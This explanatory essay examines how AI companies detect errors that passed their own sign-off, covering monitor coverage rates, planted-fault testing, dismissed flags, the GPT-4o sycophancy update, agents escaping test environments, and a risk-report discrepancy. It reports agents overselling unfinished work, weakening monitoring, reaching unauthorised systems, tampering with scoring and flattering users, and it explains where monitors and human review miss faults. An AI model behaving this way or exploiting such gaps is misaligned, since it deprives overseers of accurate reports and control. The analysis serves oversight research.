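Courts often lack records that would expose a mistake, but an AI company can keep a transcript of everything its agents do. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of serious errors that had passed their own approval processes. They found some of these errors by searching old transcripts. They also published enough figures to calculate how much of the agents' work a person reads.

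### One transcript in a million

Pistillo and colleagues collected these figures from the companies' own publications. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the number of flags: the company's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Its August 2026 risk report gives the number that people read, which is about 50 a week. It follows that:

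- the monitors scan between 50 million (100,000 ÷ 0.002) and 100 million (100,000 ÷ 0.001) transcripts a week;
- people read 0.05% of the flagged transcripts (50 ÷ 100,000), or one in 2,000;
- people read at most 0.0001% of all transcripts (50 ÷ 50 million), or one in a million.

These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues rely on the company's *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (2026), which implies that 10 to 100 of every million internal coding transcripts went to review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the two figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because OpenAI's counts transcripts that its monitoring escalated, while Anthropic's counts those that people read.

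The companies may miss little despite such low human coverage, because the monitors and filters could put every bad transcript among the 50 that people read. But a low flag rate doesn't prove that the agents behave well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in real coding sessions. In a public dataset, the judges found severe overselling, such as an agent declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions, and severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

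If 1.9% of the transcripts on Anthropic's platform contained the second kind, that would be one to two million a week, at least nine times as many as the monitors flag. The agents, tasks and definitions all differ, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic's monitors miss that many. But the 100,000 weekly flags alone don't show whether the agents behave well or the monitors miss a lot.

### Planted faults and the untested reader

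A company can measure what its monitor misses by planting faults that the monitor should flag. Apollo Research, an outside organization, has done this for two systems that approve agents' actions in place of a person, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. It added failures of varying severity to real transcripts.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises a three-week exercise inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

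All of this tests the software, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the software passes on. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that companies test monitors with planted transcripts, but that Anthropic doesn't report how many of these reach human review.

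The omission could hide most of the misses. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of planted faults, the filter puts half of those in front of a person, and the person recognises 80% of what they see. The whole process catches 38% of the faults (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8), but the company can truthfully report that its monitor catches 95%. Because one flag in 2,000 reaches a reader, the filter probably matters more than either the monitor or the person.

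Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the share of planted faults that get past both the monitors and the people. American regulators already require clinical laboratories to do something similar, by processing samples with known results alongside those of real patients. The reported share would probably still understate how often real faults get through, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

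AI systems summarise the transcripts before a person sees them, so readers may also depend on the AI more than the process suggests. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were covertly instructed to favour one option, and the people working with them chose it 86% of the time. That figure would be more informative alongside the share who would have chosen the same option without the agent.

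### Reviewers who dismissed a correct flag

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who overruled correct warnings from automated monitors. The company trains its models partly in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A flawed environment lets a model score well by cheating, and the model may then cheat elsewhere too. The monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is justified. Dismissing a flag serves as sign-off on the environment, which then stays in training.

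By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, and reinstated those only after they were fixed. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

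People who plan oversight usually put the human check last because they expect the person to correct the software, but here that order made things worse. A random audit of dismissed flags could have caught the mistakes and would have needed few readers.

To learn what harm such misses could cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as open to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model attacked simulated systems outside its test environment and tampered with its own scoring. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The flaws were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the results indicate the kind of harm that could occur but not its likely size.

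In February, Anthropic staff caught a training fault when they noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. Like the irritated skin in Utah's acne pilot, the notes revealed a fault regardless of who had approved the training environments.

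### A chatbot update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail a flawed April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard automated tests looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

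The user trial shared a weakness with the training it appeared to check. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People tend to like answers that flatter them, so a model trained partly on their immediate approval will do well in a trial that measures much the same thing. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without exposing the fault.

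The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users posted examples of the model's absurd praise online, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from their feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The users who complained about flattery came from the same population as those whose ratings had caused the problem, but they were judging the model's conduct over several answers rather than whether they liked a single one. Their complaints were therefore better evidence than a second trial would have been. They were still an incomplete check, for the same reason as complaints from insurance patients. Someone whom the chatbot had encouraged in a bad plan might have been perfectly satisfied and so had no reason to complain.

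### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents had left the environments meant to contain them. In these cases, the sign-off was the decision to run an agent in an environment that staff believed was closed or safe enough.

OpenAI has published a timeline for one incident, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A better monitor would have saved at most 15 of the roughly 168 minutes between the act and the stop, whereas a reviewer with the authority to pause the run at once could have saved more than two hours. In its technical report on another incident, OpenAI expects staff to either dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

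The first two steps were fast partly because few flags were waiting. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 readings a week, clearing them would take about 100 weeks, although a company would presumably call in more staff.

#### A search that began with a competitor's accident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an outside organisation's environment, which had internet access by mistake.

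Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If four incidents each appear in a separate transcript, a 10% sample has only a 34% chance of including any of them, and a 1% sample has about a 4% chance.

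Anthropic then searched much more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a first pass over 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The search brought the total to four incidents, including one from January that nobody had found until August.

People could not have done this search by reading. With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, someone who read 50 a week at random would find one about every 46,000 years. Reading only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would still take 3,500 years at that rate. Anthropic used its own models, along with tools for inspecting a model's internals, to work out what had happened.

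When Claude reviews Claude's conduct, the reviewer may have the same blind spot as the model it reviews. This risk is smaller here than in most reviews, because contact with an outside system leaves a trace whether or not the reviewer approves of the contact. Subtler misconduct, such as research done badly on purpose, would leave no comparable trace.

The decisive signal came from OpenAI, which had evidence that Anthropic lacked and no stake in Anthropic's earlier approvals. But nobody had designed this as a check, and it worked only because OpenAI had an accident first and chose to publish what happened. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also planned to have METR review the incidents.

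Organisations that run tests can find errors too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In September, Transluce reported finding early rogue agent activity, including attempted hacks, in a public website's records. Such records are particularly good independent evidence because the company that runs the agent controls neither the records nor who reads them.

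#### A setting that disabled two safeguards

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an error that the company's routine checks could not have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biological requests did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

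A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking that came before an answer and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer afterward. Because one setting controlled both safeguards, dangerous exchanges that were not blocked were not reviewed either. With no alerts, it looked as if there had been no dangerous requests.

Anthropic had kept the raw conversations, so it could search them once it knew about the gap, and it found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help. But for eleven months, nothing in the system would have revealed such misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that, after finding the gap, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A company can catch this kind of failure by regularly sending a harmless test request through every route to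 the model and confirming that an alert appears.

### METR and the August risk report

The error METR challenged was a judgement rather than an event. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

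Anthropic's public report of 14 August 2026 stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

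A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement could be correct and still give the wrong impression. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

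This case differs from the others because Anthropic's own staff had evidently noticed the uncertainty and written it down. The reservation appeared in the private report but not in the public one. Almost anyone comparing the two would have found the discrepancy, but even a skilled, independent reviewer could not have found it from the public report alone.

#### How good METR's evidence was

METR also made its own measurements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

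| METR's measure of acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The public numbers therefore aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two. They also apply to October, and a company that reached two then may have been below it in July. METR relied most on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

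The finding deserves to be taken seriously partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reviewer who reads the company's conclusion first may drift towards it, but METR's estimate was higher than both the company's public figure and what METR had expected.

METR had already warned about this part of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found the February report's conclusion poorly supported because it rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It added that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself, the same issue that arose in August. Anthropic also had a formal way to get a second opinion earlier. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's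 public mission, could have requested an external review but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR's review came out on 5 November, 83 days after the public report. Three days earlier, Anthropic had stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The filings don't establish that METR changed the company's mind, and Anthropic didn't concede that its August statement was wrong. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check dropped out of the assessment partway through.

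### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof with none of these uncertainties about who is right. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. Referees and editors approved its proof, which fills about 15,000 pages of articles published over several decades. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a version that a computer had checked in full (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*). Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem held.

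A referee can miss a gap in a proof because the next step looks plausible, especially if the author is an expert and the result is widely believed. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every line, including plausible ones that earlier readers skipped. People still have to confirm that the formal proof proves the right statement.

The errors had done little harm in the meantime, and a correction works as well after 40 years as after one. None of the AI companies had either advantage. There is also no fixed set of rules for deciding whether a chatbot flatters people too much or whether a risk report gives a fair impression.

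### The cases compared

The last column of the table applies the own-evidence test and asks whether the later channel could share the first one's mistake.

| Case | Sign-off | Signal at the time | What found the error | Time | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI releases the model | Testers' unease | User complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | Two days | Largely, though users' approval had helped cause the fault |
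| OpenAI agent contacts a chatbot | Staff run the agent in an environment meant to contain it | Monitor's flag | AI monitor, then a person | 15 minutes to flag, under three hours to stop | Not established |
| Claude models reach outside systems | Staff treat the test environment as closed | Transcripts, of which Anthropic reviewed a sample | Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months | The prompt was, the search only partly |
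| Flawed training environments | Reviewers dismiss correct flags | The flags | Anthropic | Not published | Not established |
| Contractor chats | Platforms run without classifiers | None, because logging was off | Anthropic | Eleven months | Not established |
| August risk report | Anthropic judges the threshold not yet met | Doubts in the private version | METR | 83 days | Partly, since METR also read Anthropic's conclusions |
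| Classification of finite simple groups | Referees and editors accept the papers | None known | Proof checker | Decades | Yes |

In most of the AI cases, the testers, the monitors or the staff who wrote the private report had already given the right warning, but the person with authority overruled it or left it out. In those cases, a rule about what must happen when a warning and an approval conflict would have helped more than another source of information. For the test environments and the contractor chats, no usable warning had reached anyone, so the companies needed checks that covered more.

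### Errors that no one has found

Companies choose which errors to publish and when. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Fortune report that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. If companies differ this much in candor, the one that publishes the most failures may be the most candid rather than the most error-prone.

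Redactions remove more information. Anthropic asks reviewers inside and outside the company to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate. This gives readers some protection, but the company chooses the reviewers.

The larger gap is the errors that every channel missed. Biologists have the same problem when counting animals they can't see, and they solve it by searching twice. Suppose two separate searches of the same transcripts each find ten incidents, five of which appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents. That puts the total at about 20, of which the two searches found 15 and missed about five.

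This *capture-recapture* method underestimates the total if both searches miss the same kind of incident. If both use the same model and it can't detect another 20 incidents, the overlap stays the same and the estimate is still 20, when the true number is 40. An organisation would need two quite different search methods, such as an AI search of transcripts and a search of outside websites' records.

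Nobody has published such a comparison for AI agents, so these cases can't give a rate of misses. Anthropic's count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts doesn't give one either, because it is only a minimum for what those transcripts contain. The count had already risen from three when the company searched more of them.
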